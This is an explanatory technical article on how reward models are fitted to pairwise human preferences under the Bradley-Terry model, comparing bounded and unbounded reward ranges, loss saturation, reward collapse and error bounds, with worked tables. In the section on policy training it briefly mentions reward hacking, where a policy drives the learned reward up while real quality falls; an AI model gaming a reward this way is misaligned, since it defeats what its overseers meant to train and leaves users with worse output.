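# Bounded and unbounded rewards in preference-based reward model training

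## How is a reward model fitted to preferences, and where can a bound be placed?

A reward model is a function, now almost always a neural network, that takes an item and returns a single number for how good the item is. The item may be a chatbot's answer to a prompt or a short clip of a simulated robot. Engineers use the number to train a second system, the policy, which generates the answers or controls the robot. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that outputs the reward model scores highly become more common.

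Engineers fit the score to people's judgements because for many tasks nobody can write it down. People recognise a helpful answer or a clean backflip without being able to define either, but asking a person to judge every attempt is far too expensive when training takes hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, asked people to compare a small sample of behaviour, fitted a reward to those comparisons and used it to score the rest. Their agents learned Atari games and simulated locomotion with human feedback on less than 1% of their interactions. Researchers then applied the method to language models, where it is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it as one component of today's post-training, alongside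 supervised fine-tuning on instructions and reinforcement learning on problems with verifiable answers.

This procedure doesn't limit the size of the reward. An engineer can leave the reward unbounded or restrict it to a fixed range, and the choice affects which preferences the model can represent, how it learns from each comparison, and how the policy later responds to the rewards.

### What a comparison records

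In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, a contractor watched two clips of one to two seconds each and usually answered within five seconds. The database stored both clips with a label that put all its weight on the preferred clip, or half on each if the contractor judged the clips equally good. Pairs that the contractor could not compare were left out. For language models, each record holds a prompt, two responses and a mark for the preferred one.

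Annotators can also rank several responses at once. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI did this for its InstructGPT models. Each labeler ranked four to nine responses to a prompt, which gave 6 to 36 pairs.

Each comparison records which answer the annotator preferred, but not by how much. An annotator who finds the preferred answer slightly clearer makes the same choice as one who finds the rejected answer dangerous. The choice is also a subjective judgment of quality. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists influences on it, including the instructions, cultural context and time pressure, and points out that labelers may reward confidence in a wrong answer. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. When engineers pool many people's choices, the fitted score reflects the sampling and the loss function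 as well as the people, so *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns against reading it as a neutral "human preference".

### From choices to a loss

To get numbers out of such marks, one needs an assumption about how rewards produce choices. The usual one comes from the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who in 1952 gave every item a positive strength p and supposed that item i beats item j with probability p_i / (p_i + p_j). Write each strength as p = e^r, where r is the reward, and divide top and bottom by e^(r_i):

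P(i beats j) = e^(r_i) / (e^(r_i) + e^(r_j)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_i − r_j))) = σ(Δ)

Here Δ = r_i − r_j is the reward gap and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. In this model, called the Bradley-Terry model, the gap is the logarithm of the odds that i wins. Chess ratings work the same way, since the difference between two players' Elo points predicts how often one beats the other. For a clip with many steps, Christiano and colleagues took r to be the sum of the rewards at each step.

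Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, give a set of assumptions under which people's choices would follow the Bradley-Terry curve. Every response has one true reward. Each annotator adds a personal bias to each response and picks the one with the higher total, so the randomness comes from which annotator sees the pair. The result is exactly the Bradley-Terry model if the difference between the two biases follows a standard logistic distribution, and Thurstone's 1927 model, whose curve has a similar shape, if the difference is Gaussian. Sun and colleagues attribute the preference for the logistic version to better empirical fit and mathematical convenience. The curve is therefore a modelling choice, and claims about very large reward gaps depend heavily on it.

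Maximum likelihood then supplies the loss. The idea is to pick the rewards under which the observed choices would have been most probable. Suppose there are n independent comparisons, and let Δ₁ to Δₙ be the winner's reward minus the loser's in each. The model gives the whole dataset the probability σ(Δ₁) × … × σ(Δₙ). Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum; changing the sign turns a maximum into a minimum; dividing by n gives an average:

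average loss = −(1/n) × [log σ(Δ₁) + … + log σ(Δₙ)]

Each term −log σ(Δ) is the logistic preference loss, which some papers write equivalently as log(1 + e^(−Δ)). Lambert explains that in practice engineers take a language model, attach a small linear layer that outputs one number, and adjust the network's parameters to lower this loss.

Treating comparisons as independent is an idealisation, because pairs from one ranking share responses. When OpenAI shuffled these pairs into a single dataset, the reward model overfitted after one pass. Keeping all the pairs from a prompt together in one training step prevented this.

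The slope of the loss with respect to the gap is σ(Δ) − 1, which is always negative, so every training step raises the winner's reward and lowers the loser's. If a pair is compared repeatedly, the loss is lowest when the predicted win rate matches the observed one. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) shows this by rewriting the loss as a distance between the predicted and observed distributions. For example, if A beats B in 80 of 100 trials, the best gap is log(0.8/0.2), about 1.39. But Sun and colleagues note that in language-model datasets each response is typically compared with only one other, once, so the network has to infer win rates from similar responses elsewhere in the data.

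If the model gives response A a reward of 2.0 and response B a reward of 0.5, the gap is 1.5 and the predicted probability that a person prefers A is σ(1.5) = 0.818. If the person does choose A, the loss is −log 0.818 = 0.201. The table repeats the calculation with both rewards shifted by 10, with both doubled, and with both halved.

| Rewards of A and B | Gap Δ | Probability that A wins | Loss if A wins | Loss if B wins |
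|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 and 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.818 | 0.201 | 1.701 |
| 12.0 and 10.5 | 1.5 | 0.818 | 0.201 | 1.701 |
| 4.0 and 1.0 | 3.0 | 0.953 | 0.049 | 3.049 |
| 1.0 and 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.679 | 0.387 | 1.137 |

### The zero and the unit of reward

Adding the same constant to both rewards does not change the predicted preference, because the constant cancels in the subtraction, so preference data cannot determine where zero lies. If annotators only compare responses to the same prompt, each prompt's rewards can be shifted by a different constant without affecting the fit. Engineers therefore set the zero by convention. OpenAI shifted InstructGPT's rewards so that answers written by labelers averaged 0, and Christiano and colleagues standardised theirs to zero mean and constant standard deviation. Leaving the zero undetermined does little harm. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) explains that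 when annotators see everything relevant, exact choice probabilities determine the total reward of each sequence up to a single constant, which does not affect which policy is best.

Multiplying the rewards does change the predictions. Doubling them kept the order of A and B but moved the prediction from 82% to 95%. So the data do constrain the size of the gaps, but only relative to the noise in people's choices. If the annotators' biases spread b times as widely, the probability becomes σ(Δ/b), and no number of comparisons can distinguish a gap of 3 with b = 2 from a gap of 1.5 with b = 1. Economists who model consumer choice have the same problem. The usual remedy, given in Bierlaire's *Derivation of the logit model*, is to set the noise scale to 1 and let the estimated coefficients absorb it. Bierlaire adds that the scale still exists even though nobody can identify it.

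With that convention, a reward gap of one unit means that the higher-scoring response is preferred with odds of e to 1, or about 73% of the time. The scale therefore depends on the annotators. If careful annotators pick A over B 95% of the time, the fitted gap is 2.94, but if hurried ones pick A 75% of the time, it is 1.10. If all InstructGPT pairs had the same gap and labelers chose independently, agreement of 72.6% would mean that each labeler picked the favoured response about 84% of the time, a gap of roughly 1.6. Real gaps vary from pair to pair, and some must be far larger.

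Annotators' errors carry information about the size of a reward gap. If annotators never erred, a gap of 0.1 and a gap of 10 would leave identical records. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove this for sequences of actions in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. With unlimited data, choices with Bradley-Terry noise determine the sizes of reward differences, whereas noiseless choices determine only the order of the sequences, so any positive multiple of the reward fits them equally well. They stress that the result relies on the exact form of the noise, and that human data rarely follow it perfectly.

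### Training the policy

Once the reward model is trained, engineers usually train the policy to maximise the average reward minus β, the KL coefficient, times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. This divergence measures how far the policy's distribution of outputs has moved from that of a reference policy, typically the model before this stage. The penalty guards against reward hacking, in which the learned reward rises while the quality it should measure falls. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives the exact solution, in which the best policy produces output y with probability proportional to the reference probability times e^(r(y)/β). Adding the same constant to every reward also leaves this policy unchanged, but differences between rewards affect it. With β = 0.5, if A's reward is 1.5 higher than B's, the reference policy's odds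 of A against B are multiplied by e³, or about 20.

That formula implies that when training uses a KL penalty, the sizes of rewards affect the policy, as well as their order. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, and shrinking large reward gaps more than small ones changes the policy in a way that no single β can undo. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to put responses in the right order, since any increasing transformation of the true reward leads to the same optimum. This is right for a system that samples several answers and keeps the highest-scoring one, but not for training with a KL penalty.

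### Three places for a bound

Papers use "bounded reward" for three different things. In theoretical work, it is often an assumption about the true reward, which is assumed to generate people's choices. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025), for example, posits an underlying reward function and assumes it is bounded before turning to estimation. This assumption limits how consistently people can choose one response over another, which makes proofs possible. The reward network's own output may or may not be bounded.

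A bound can also be built into the reward model itself by limiting its output. The standard linear layer has no such limit, but an engineer can add one by passing its output through a function like tanh, which stays between −1 and 1, and multiplying the result by a chosen constant. Because the limit is in place during fitting, it changes what the model learns from the comparisons. A penalty on large rewards is a softer constraint that discourages them but still allows them. *ChatGLM-RLHF* (2024) describes adding a loss term that pulls scores towards zero, after they fluctuated heavily during training.

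Finally, an engineer can fit an unbounded model and transform its output before policy training, for instance by clipping rewards above a threshold. This step doesn't use the preference comparisons or change the reward model's own predictions. Rescaling the rewards does not bound them. Even after standardisation, which fixes their spread, a single reward can lie arbitrarily far from the mean.

A bound can apply to the true reward assumed in a theorem, to the reward model's outputs during fitting, or to its rewards after fitting. Let R be the largest allowed reward minus the smallest, and suppose people prefer A to B 95.3% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 3.0 because σ(3.0) = 0.953. A theorem that assumes the true reward has R = 4 covers this case, but its assumption doesn't constrain the reward model. A reward model whose outputs are limited to R = 2 can predict a preference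 of at most σ(2), or 88.1%, however many comparisons it is trained on. If an engineer instead fits an unbounded model and then clips its rewards to a range of 2, the unclipped rewards still predict 95.3%, but the policy trains on a gap of at most 2.

Christiano and colleagues capped the predicted probability instead. They assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, reasoning that people make some mistakes however large the reward difference Δ is. The prediction becomes 0.05 + 0.9 × σ(Δ), which stays between 5% and 95% while the rewards can still grow.

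### Loss saturation and output saturation

Loss saturation means that the logistic loss hardly changes with the gap once the gap is large and positive. It comes from the Bradley-Terry curve, so it affects models with or without a bound on their output.

Output saturation occurs when a bounded output function such as tanh flattens near its limits, so that a change in its input hardly changes the reward. It depends on the reward of a single item, not on the gap between the two rewards in a pair, so it can slow learning even when the model has ranked the pair wrongly and the loss is still steep.

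## How does the reward range change the loss?

The size of the logistic loss's slope, 1 − σ(Δ), is the probability the model assigns to the response the annotator rejected. Both this probability and the loss shrink as the gap Δ grows. The table shows how fast they shrink when the annotator picks the response the model already scores higher.

| Gap Δ | Probability of the observed choice | Loss | Size of the gradient |
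|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 | 0.269 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 | 0.119 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| 6 | 0.9975 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.000045 | 0.000045 |

Once the gap reaches about 4, the last two columns are nearly equal, because log(1 + e^(−Δ)) and 1 − σ(Δ) both approach e^(−Δ). Each additional unit of gap divides the loss and the gradient by about 2.7. Widening a gap from 0 to 2 lowers the loss by 0.566, while widening it from 6 to 10 lowers it by less than 0.003, which would be hard to notice in the average training loss. But the policy can respond very differently to gaps of 6 and 10. With a KL coefficient of β = 0.5, a gap of 6 multiplies the reference policy's odds by about 163,000, and a gap of 10 by about 485 million.

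The loss is flat only on the side where the annotator prefers the response that the model scores much higher. If the annotator picks the response that the model scores 6 points lower, the loss is 6.0025 and the gradient is 0.9975. One such choice narrows the gap as strongly as 403 choices that agree with the model widen it, so a gap of 6 is stable only if annotators disagree with the model in about one of every 404 comparisons.

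If annotators always agree, the logistic loss keeps widening the gap between the chosen and rejected responses' rewards even after the model ranks them correctly, but the gradient shrinks as the gap grows. With other training signals, this widening can destabilize training. *IRPM* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train generative reward models, which are language models that write a score as part of their output. When the training signal was how strongly the model preferred the chosen response, the scores kept spreading after the ranking was correct, and training collapsed. A bounded signal that depended only on the ranking was more stable but gave much sparser feedback. *IRPM* attributes the collapse to the preference-strength signal being incompatible with its reinforcement learning algorithm, GRPO, so the result doesn't directly apply to the logistic loss.

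### What a range permits

If all rewards lie within a range R, the gap between any two of them lies between −R and R. The logistic function always increases with the gap and the loss always decreases, so the limits follow directly:

σ(−R) ≤ predicted probability ≤ σ(R)

log(1 + e^(−R)) ≤ loss on one comparison ≤ log(1 + e^R)

The table above therefore also lists these limits, with its first column read as R. For example, a range of 4 allows predictions up to 98.2% and losses down to 0.018. The upper limit on the loss is R plus the lower limit, so a narrow range also restricts how much one surprising choice can add to the loss.

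With R = 1, no predicted probability can exceed 0.731 and no comparison can have a loss below 0.313, even if every annotator agrees. Suppose people prefer A to B 95% of the time. Averaged over many comparisons of this pair, the loss is

0.95 × log(1 + e^(−Δ)) + 0.05 × log(1 + e^Δ)

and its slope is σ(Δ) − 0.95. Without a bound, training settles where the slope is zero, at a gap of 2.94. With R = 1 the gap stops at 1, where the slope is 0.731 − 0.95 = −0.219. A net push of 0.219 towards a wider gap remains, and neither more training nor more data of the same kind removes it.

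The average loss at the bound is 0.363, compared with 0.199 for the best unbounded fit. No model can get below 0.199 on this pair, because annotators disagree 5% of the time. The remaining 0.165 comes from the bound. An engineer who sees only the total loss can't tell whether it is high because the bound is tight or because the annotators are noisy.

A reward model can represent a preference rate p only if its reward range is at least log(p/(1 − p)). This minimum is 2.94 for 95%, 4.60 for 99% and 6.91 for 99.9%. Dividing the dissent rate, 1 − p, by ten adds about 2.3 to the minimum, and unanimous preference would need an infinite range.

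Engineers can avoid an infinite target for the reward gap by changing the label instead of the range. *Command A* (2025), the technical report on a language model from the company Cohere, describes training a reward model with a target probability of 0.999 for gold-labelled pairs and 0.5 for ties. The loss on a gold pair is then lowest at a gap of 6.91. This gives each pair a finite target without limiting the overall range of rewards. For example, if A should beat B by 6.91 and B should beat C by 6.91, A and C end up 13.8 apart.

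### Range and multiplier

Some papers put a multiplier k inside the logistic function and predict σ(kΔ). With rewards in [0, 1] and k = 4, the largest predicted preference is σ(4), or 98.2%, the same as with rewards in [0, 4] and no multiplier. Multiplying every reward by k and dropping the multiplier leaves all the predictions and losses unchanged. The fit depends only on the product of k and the rewards, so readers need to know k as well as the reward range to tell how strong a preference a model can represent.

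The multiplier k is 1/b, where b is the noise scale from the previous section. Folding k into the rewards is harmless when they are unbounded, but if they are restricted to a fixed interval, the rescaled rewards may not fit within it.

Theoretical papers often use [0, 1] with k = 1. Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, do so when they introduce the Bradley-Terry model, although their algorithm is for preferences that no single reward can represent. Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, use the same convention for results that depend on the Bradley-Terry model. They study a learner that chooses responses round by round, and they use the same interval for numerical rewards and pairwise preferences.

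When a learner observes rewards directly, the reward range is mostly a choice of units. When it learns from preferences, restricting rewards to [0, 1] implies that, for every pair, labelers choose the worse response at least 26.9% of the time. InstructGPT's data contradict this. If two labelers choose independently and each picks the better response at most 73.1% of the time, they agree at most 0.731² + 0.269² = 60.7% of the time, but OpenAI reported 72.6% agreement. A theorem proved for [0, 1] may well extend to a wider range, but one has to check how its constants grow.

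Dividing the reward range by some factor and multiplying k by the same factor leaves the predictions unchanged, but it affects other parts of the pipeline. The gradient of the loss with respect to the preferred response's reward is k(σ(kΔ) − 1), so at the same predicted probability, it is four times as large with k = 4 as with k = 1. Adding a multiplier without changing the learning rate therefore changes the speed of training. The policy is also trained on the rewards without the multiplier, so getting the same policy from rewards in [0, 1] with k = 4 as from rewards in [0, 4] with k = 1 requires dividing β by 4, for instance from 0.5 to 0.125.

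### When the whole set of rewards does not fit

A reward range can be wide enough for each pair that annotators find close but too narrow for all the rewards together. Suppose people prefer A to B 95% of the time and B to C 95% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, each preference corresponds to a reward gap of 2.94. These gaps add, so A and C should be 5.89 apart, which corresponds to people preferring A to C 99.7% of the time.

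In the next case, R = 4, the three pairs have equal weight in the loss, and A is preferred to C at the Bradley-Terry rate of 99.7%. Each pair's loss falls as its gap widens towards the true value, so A moves to the top of the range and C to the bottom. The comparison with A pushes B down and the comparison with C pushes it up, and the two balance when B is exactly midway. The fitted gaps compare with the true ones as follows.

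| Pair | True gap | True preference | Fitted gap with R = 4 | Fitted preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 2.94 | 95.0% | 2.00 | 88.1% |
| B over C | 2.94 | 95.0% | 2.00 | 88.1% |
| A over C | 5.89 | 99.7% | 4.00 | 98.2% |

The prediction for the extreme pair is off by only 1.5 percentage points, while the predictions for the adjacent pairs are off by 7, even though either pair's reward gap would fit within the range by itself. A bound that restricts the extreme rewards thus also distorts the smaller gaps between adjacent pairs. This distortion carries over to the policy. With β = 0.5, training multiplies the odds of A against B by about 55, whereas the true gap would have multiplied them by 361.

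The fitted reward also depends on how many comparisons of each pair the engineers collected. If the dataset contains three times as many comparisons of A with B as of B with C, the best position for B moves from the midpoint down to 1.65 above C. The model then predicts 91.3% for A over B and 83.9% for B over C, although people's preferences haven't changed. If R were at least 5.89, these proportions would make no difference, because one set of rewards could match all three rates.

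Long rankings need a wide reward range. If an annotator ranks nine responses, and people prefer each one to the next 75% of the time, the rewards of the top and bottom responses differ by 8.8. An engineer who picks R based on the strongest possible preference between two typical responses will therefore set it too low.

This assumes that the Bradley-Terry curve is correct, and the gap of 5.89 between A and C is extrapolated from it. Suppose annotators make mistakes 5% of the time no matter how different the responses are, so they also prefer A to C 95% of the time. The best unbounded fit then puts neighbouring items 2.31 apart, predicting 91% for the adjacent pairs and 99% for A over C. So even unbounded rewards underestimate the adjacent preferences, because no set of Bradley-Terry rewards can match three rates of 95%.

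Even a correctly chosen range causes a milder version of the same problem when data are limited. In *Stretching the Effectiveness of MLE from Accuracy to Bias for Pairwise Comparisons*, Wang, Shah and Ravi (2019) simulated 25 items with true rewards evenly spaced from −1 to 1, so R = 2, and five comparisons of every pair. They fitted one number per item by maximum likelihood within that same range and repeated the simulation 5,000 times. On average, the fit underestimated the top items and overestimated the bottom ones. If an item's true reward is 1, chance can push its estimate below 1 but the bound keeps it from going above, so the errors can't cancel.

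The remedy is to fit inside a range somewhat wider than the true one. In the simulation, a range of 4 greatly reduced the largest bias. With d items and m comparisons of each pair, the worst bias is provably at least of order 1/√(dm) under the exact range, but at most of order 1/(dm), apart from logarithmic factors, under any fixed wider range. The mean squared error is of order 1/m in both cases. Removing the range doesn't work for this estimator, because an item that happens to win every comparison gets an infinite reward.

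The theorem covers tournaments in which every item is compared with every other, whereas comparisons in language-model datasets are sparse. Still, the cause of the bias is simple enough that one would expect it in other settings too, which is a reason to make the reward range somewhat wider than the largest gap one believes exists between two items.

### How a ranking fills a fixed interval

In the three-item example, the win rates determined how far apart the rewards should be. A single ranking gives only the order, because it contains no repeated comparisons from which to calculate win rates. If the rewards must stay inside an interval, the loss function determines their spacing.

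Song, Cai and colleagues (2023) derived that spacing in *Reward Collapse in Aligning Large Language Models*. They assume that rewards lie in [0, 1], that each prompt comes with a complete, error-free ranking of responses, and that the network is large enough to give every response whatever reward minimises the loss. The loss on each prompt sums −log σ(kΔ) over all pairs in the ranking, so for a given number of responses it depends only on the ranks and rewards, not on the responses' content. Minimising it therefore gives every prompt the same set of rewards, which Song and colleagues call reward collapse.

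For five ranked responses, solving directly with k = 1 shows that the rewards that minimize the loss are 1, 1, 0.5, 0 and 0. The second-best response ties with the best, even though it ranks lower. When its reward is 1, its comparisons with the three lower responses raise it with a combined push of 0.378 + 0.269 + 0.269 = 0.915, while its comparison with the top response lowers it with a push of only 0.5, so it stays at the upper bound. With k = 4, distant responses push much less and the ties break, giving 1, 0.82, 0.5, 0.18 and 0.

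Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model need only preserve the order of answers. The tie matters to this argument because a narrow range can destroy that order. A system that samples several answers and keeps the highest-scoring one would then have to choose between the best two at random.

For long rankings, Song and colleagues prove that some minimum share of the responses must have rewards at each end of the interval. The argument is similar to the five-response case. If a response is at the top of the interval and a share p of all responses are ranked above it and tied with it, each of those pushes its reward down by 0.5. When k = 1, each response ranked below it pushes its reward up by at least 0.269, since no gap can be wider than the interval. The response therefore stays at the top as long as 0.5p is smaller than 0.269(1 − p), which holds until p reaches 0.35. So at least 35%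 of responses have a reward of exactly 1, and by symmetry at least 35% have exactly 0. The guaranteed share at each end falls to 3.5% with k = 4 and below 0.01% with k = 10.

A larger multiplier leaves fewer rewards near the ends of the range, but the spacing still doesn't depend on the prompt. Five answers that differ only in wording would get the same rewards as five answers of which two are dangerous, and training with a single β would shift the policy equally far in both cases. Song and colleagues propose choosing a different function of the gap for different kinds of prompt. This lets the spacing vary, but the engineer has to know how it should vary, and the rankings don't contain that information.

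This result describes the end of training, when the network has fitted every ranking, so how much it matters in practice depends on how long engineers train. In one test, Song and colleagues trained GPT-Neo-1.3B, a small language model, for ten passes over 128 prompts with five responses each. A network of that size can memorise 640 responses. Reward models for deployed systems are usually trained on far more data for far fewer passes. *Command A*, for example, describes a first training stage limited to one pass because the model began to memorise. A network that hasn't memorised the data must give similar rewards to similar responses, so disagreements among annotators across those responses provide some of the information about gap size that a single ranking lacks.

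Song and colleagues presented the work as a workshop poster. It is best read as an exact result about a limiting case, accompanied by small experiments. Xiao, Li and colleagues later used a similar name, "preference collapse", for a different problem in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024), where minority preferences nearly disappear from the trained policy. They trace this to the KL penalty, so it can occur even when the reward model is exactly right and the reward is unbounded.

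## Why does a saturated loss reveal little about errors in the reward?

Reward gaps of 4.6 and 6.9 correspond to preference rates of 99% and 99.9%, which differ on average by only about one dissenting choice in a hundred comparisons. Because only these rare disagreements distinguish one large gap from another, a model can get large gaps badly wrong and still fit the preference data almost perfectly.

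### The information in one comparison

Suppose annotators compare A with B m times and choose A with probability p = σ(Δ). The observed share of choices for A has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/m). To convert an error in this share into an error in the gap, divide it by the slope of the logistic curve. That slope is the curvature σ′(Δ), which also equals p(1 − p), so

standard error of the gap = √(σ′(Δ)/m) / σ′(Δ) = 1/√(m × σ′(Δ))

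Each comparison therefore contributes σ′(Δ) to the Fisher information about the gap. That quantity is also the second derivative of the logistic loss, whichever response wins, so a comparison gives almost no information about the size of the gap where the loss is close to a straight line.

A standard error of 0.5 requires m = 4/σ′(Δ) comparisons and gives a 95% interval of about one unit on either side of the estimate.

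| True gap Δ | People who prefer A | Curvature σ′(Δ) | Comparisons needed | Dissenting choices expected among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 16 | 8 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 0.105 | 38 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 0.0177 | 227 | 4.1 |
| 6 | 99.75% | 0.0025 | 1,600 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.000045 | 88,000 | 4.0 |

The last column shows why the number of comparisons needed grows with the gap. Once the gap is large, the number of dissenting choices is what matters, and about four are enough. Each extra unit of gap makes dissent 2.7 times rarer, so annotators have to make 2.7 times as many comparisons to produce those four.

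These counts rest on a large-sample approximation, which is rough when the estimate depends on four events. At a gap of 6, there is about a 2% chance that nobody dissents in 1,600 comparisons, in which case the maximum-likelihood estimate of the gap is infinite. With 16 comparisons, the chance is 96%.

Language-model datasets rarely repeat a pair, so for them the table gives only a rough idea of how many similar pairs the network needs, assuming those pairs have the same gap.

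### What an error adds to the loss

The training loss shows the same problem. If the true gap is Δ* and the model's gap is Δ, the expected loss on a comparison is

log(1 + e^Δ) − σ(Δ*) × Δ

The expected loss is lowest when the predicted reward gap Δ equals the true gap Δ*, and the excess loss is the amount above that minimum. If two responses are equally good and the model predicts a gap of 1, the excess loss is 0.120. If the true gap is 6 and the model predicts 7, the excess loss is 0.0009. The predicted gap is off by 1 in both cases, but the excess loss is over a hundred times smaller in the second.

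Testing on held-out data doesn't help much. If the true gap for a pair is 6, and one model predicts 6 while another predicts 7, the difference in their average loss over 1,000 fresh comparisons of that pair has a standard error of 0.0016, nearly twice the expected difference.

Training corrects large overestimates of a reward gap far more weakly than large underestimates. When the true gap is 6, underestimating it by 1 adds 0.0018 to the expected loss, about twice as much as overestimating it by 1. The slope of the expected loss is the predicted preference rate minus the true one. At a gap of 6, the true dissent rate is 0.25%. A model with a gap of 5 predicts 0.67%, which is 0.42 percentage points too high, while a model with a gap of 7 predicts 0.09%, only 0.16 points too low. The predicted dissent rate can't fall below zero, so the slope never exceeds 0.0025 however large the overestimate.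 The asymmetry grows with the size of the error. Fitted gaps of 2 and 10 are both wrong by 4, but the excess loss is 0.115 at 2 and 0.0075 at 10.

### Error bounds that need a bounded reward

A reward model shares its parameters across many pairs, so theorists want a bound on its error over the whole dataset. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove one for a simplified model. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of d fixed features of the prompt and response, such as the activations a language model feeds into its last layer. Only the weights are unknown, and both the true and fitted rewards must lie in a range R. With n comparisons, the maximum-likelihood fit then satisfies the following with probability at least 1 − δ:

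root-mean-square gap error ≤ (C/γ) × √((d + log(1/δ))/n), where γ = 1/(2 + e^R + e^(−R))

C is a universal constant, and the average is over the pairs in the dataset. The full lemma also has a regularisation term, which drops out when the comparisons determine all the weights. γ equals σ(R)(1 − σ(R)), which is σ′(R), the curvature at the widest allowed gap. The exponents in the printed lemma are half this size, but the proof uses R because two rewards at opposite ends of the range differ by R.

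Every gap lies between −R and R, so the loss has curvature of at least γ everywhere. Moving the weights away from their true values therefore raises the loss by at least γ times the mean squared gap error, apart from a term for the slope at the true weights. The fitted weights have a loss no higher than the true weights, so γ times the mean squared gap error can't exceed the size of the slope term. The slope at the true weights is an average of random terms with mean zero, because agreements and disagreements balance at the correct rates, and it shrinks like √(d/n). Dividing by γ completes the proof.

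Without a bound on the reward, the first step fails because the curvature, though positive at every finite gap, gets arbitrarily close to zero, so no positive γ is a lower bound for all gaps. Bounding the reward range gives the curvature a positive minimum, which falls by a factor of about 2.7 for each unit added to the range. Going from R = 4 to R = 6 makes the error bound 7.2 times larger, and restoring the original bound takes 51 times as much data.

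For the single pair in the table, going from a gap of 4 to a gap of 6 increased the number of comparisons needed only 7.2 times. The theorem is more pessimistic for two reasons. It treats every comparison as if its gap were R, although many pairs are much closer. It also allows the random part of the slope to be as large at wide gaps as at narrow ones, although it is small on average at wide gaps because dissent is rare there. A wider allowed range weakens the guarantee but doesn't necessarily make the fit worse. The next section covers whether the data needed must grow this fast with 1/γ, the constant κ.

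The theorem also has two limits unrelated to saturation. Zhu and colleagues' extension to rewards that are nonlinear in their parameters has an extra error term that doesn't vanish as the data grow, and they leave its removal as an open problem. Also, an average over the dataset can hide a large error on a rarely compared pair. In one of their examples, all but one of the comparisons are between two poor responses. The remaining comparison is between a poor response and one whose reward is higher by 1, and the poor response is preferred 27% of the time. When that happens, the fitted reward tends to rank a poor response first, however many comparisons of the other pair there are.

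#### From excess loss to reward error

A lemma by Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, doesn't require a linear reward. It covers any class of reward functions with range R that is convex, meaning that if it contains two functions it also contains every weighted average of them. Let r* be the function in the class with the lowest expected loss. Every other function r in the class satisfies

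mean squared difference between the gaps of r and r* ≤ (2/σ′(R)) × excess loss of r over r*

The argument again uses the minimum curvature, which puts the loss on each pair above its tangent at r* by at least σ′(R)/2 times the squared difference in gaps. The average of these tangents over pairs can't slope downwards from r* towards r, because then a mixture of the two rewards would have a lower loss than r*.

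The next table applies the lemma to an excess loss of 0.001, a difference that few engineers would notice in a training curve.

| Range R | 1/σ′(R) | Largest possible root-mean-square gap error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.5 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 57 | 0.34 |
| 6 | 405 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 22,000 | 6.6 |

A nearly optimal loss means nearly optimal gaps when R = 2, but when R = 10 the gaps can still be wrong by several units. However, the lemma measures distance from the best function in the class, which may itself be far from the true reward if the range is too narrow. The first row is therefore weak evidence of accuracy when people's real preferences need a range of 6. Neural networks with a fixed architecture also generally don't form a convex class.

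Pukdee and colleagues use the lemma to study datasets in which engineers sample N responses, label the best one as chosen and pair it with another from the same batch. In their model the better response always wins, so an unbounded reward has no finite optimum (the separable case). As N grows, the best bounded reward approaches a reference reward that they can write down exactly for a simpler design, in which the rejected response is drawn separately.

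In that reference reward, the gap between two responses grows roughly in proportion to N. For responses at the 90th and 50th percentiles of quality, each additional sample adds about log(0.9/0.5) = 0.59 to the gap, so the gap is around 9 when N = 16. A reward class wide enough to allow this gap has 1/σ′(R) of about 8,000 or more. Increasing N to get clearer comparisons therefore also weakens the lemma's guarantee about the size of the gaps.

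#### Which pairs to compare

Sun and colleagues prove a convergence result for neural networks that take fixed embeddings of the prompt and response as input. If the true preference probabilities are smooth enough and training gets close to the lowest possible loss, the predicted probabilities converge to the true ones as the data grow, though more slowly for higher-dimensional embeddings. They convert the error in the probability to an error in the reward gap by dividing it by p(1 − p), the curvature of the loss, evaluated at some probability between the true and predicted values. An error of 0.1 percentage points in the probability corresponds to an error of 0.004 in a gap near 0, but of about 0.3 to 0.5 in a gap of 6.

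They conclude that annotators should compare responses that are relatively close in reward. The formula for the standard error supports this. Measuring a gap of 6 directly with a standard error of 0.5 takes about 1,600 comparisons. Using two intermediate responses to divide the gap into three gaps of 2 gives the same precision for their sum with about 340 comparisons in total. Dividing a gap of 10 into five gaps of 2 reduces the number from 88,000 to about 950. This reduction depends on having suitable intermediate responses and on the Bradley-Terry assumption that gaps add up. If annotators also make random errors at a fixed rate, the sum can be wrong even when its standard error is small.

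### Small changes in strong preferences

A second problem is that the flat ends of the logistic curve let a small change in one strong preference cause a large change in another prediction. Suppose people prefer A to C 99% of the time and B to C 99% of the time. The model then gives A and B equal rewards and predicts 50% for A over B. If the preference for A over C rises by 0.9 percentage points to 99.9%, the prediction for A over B rises by 41 points to 91%.

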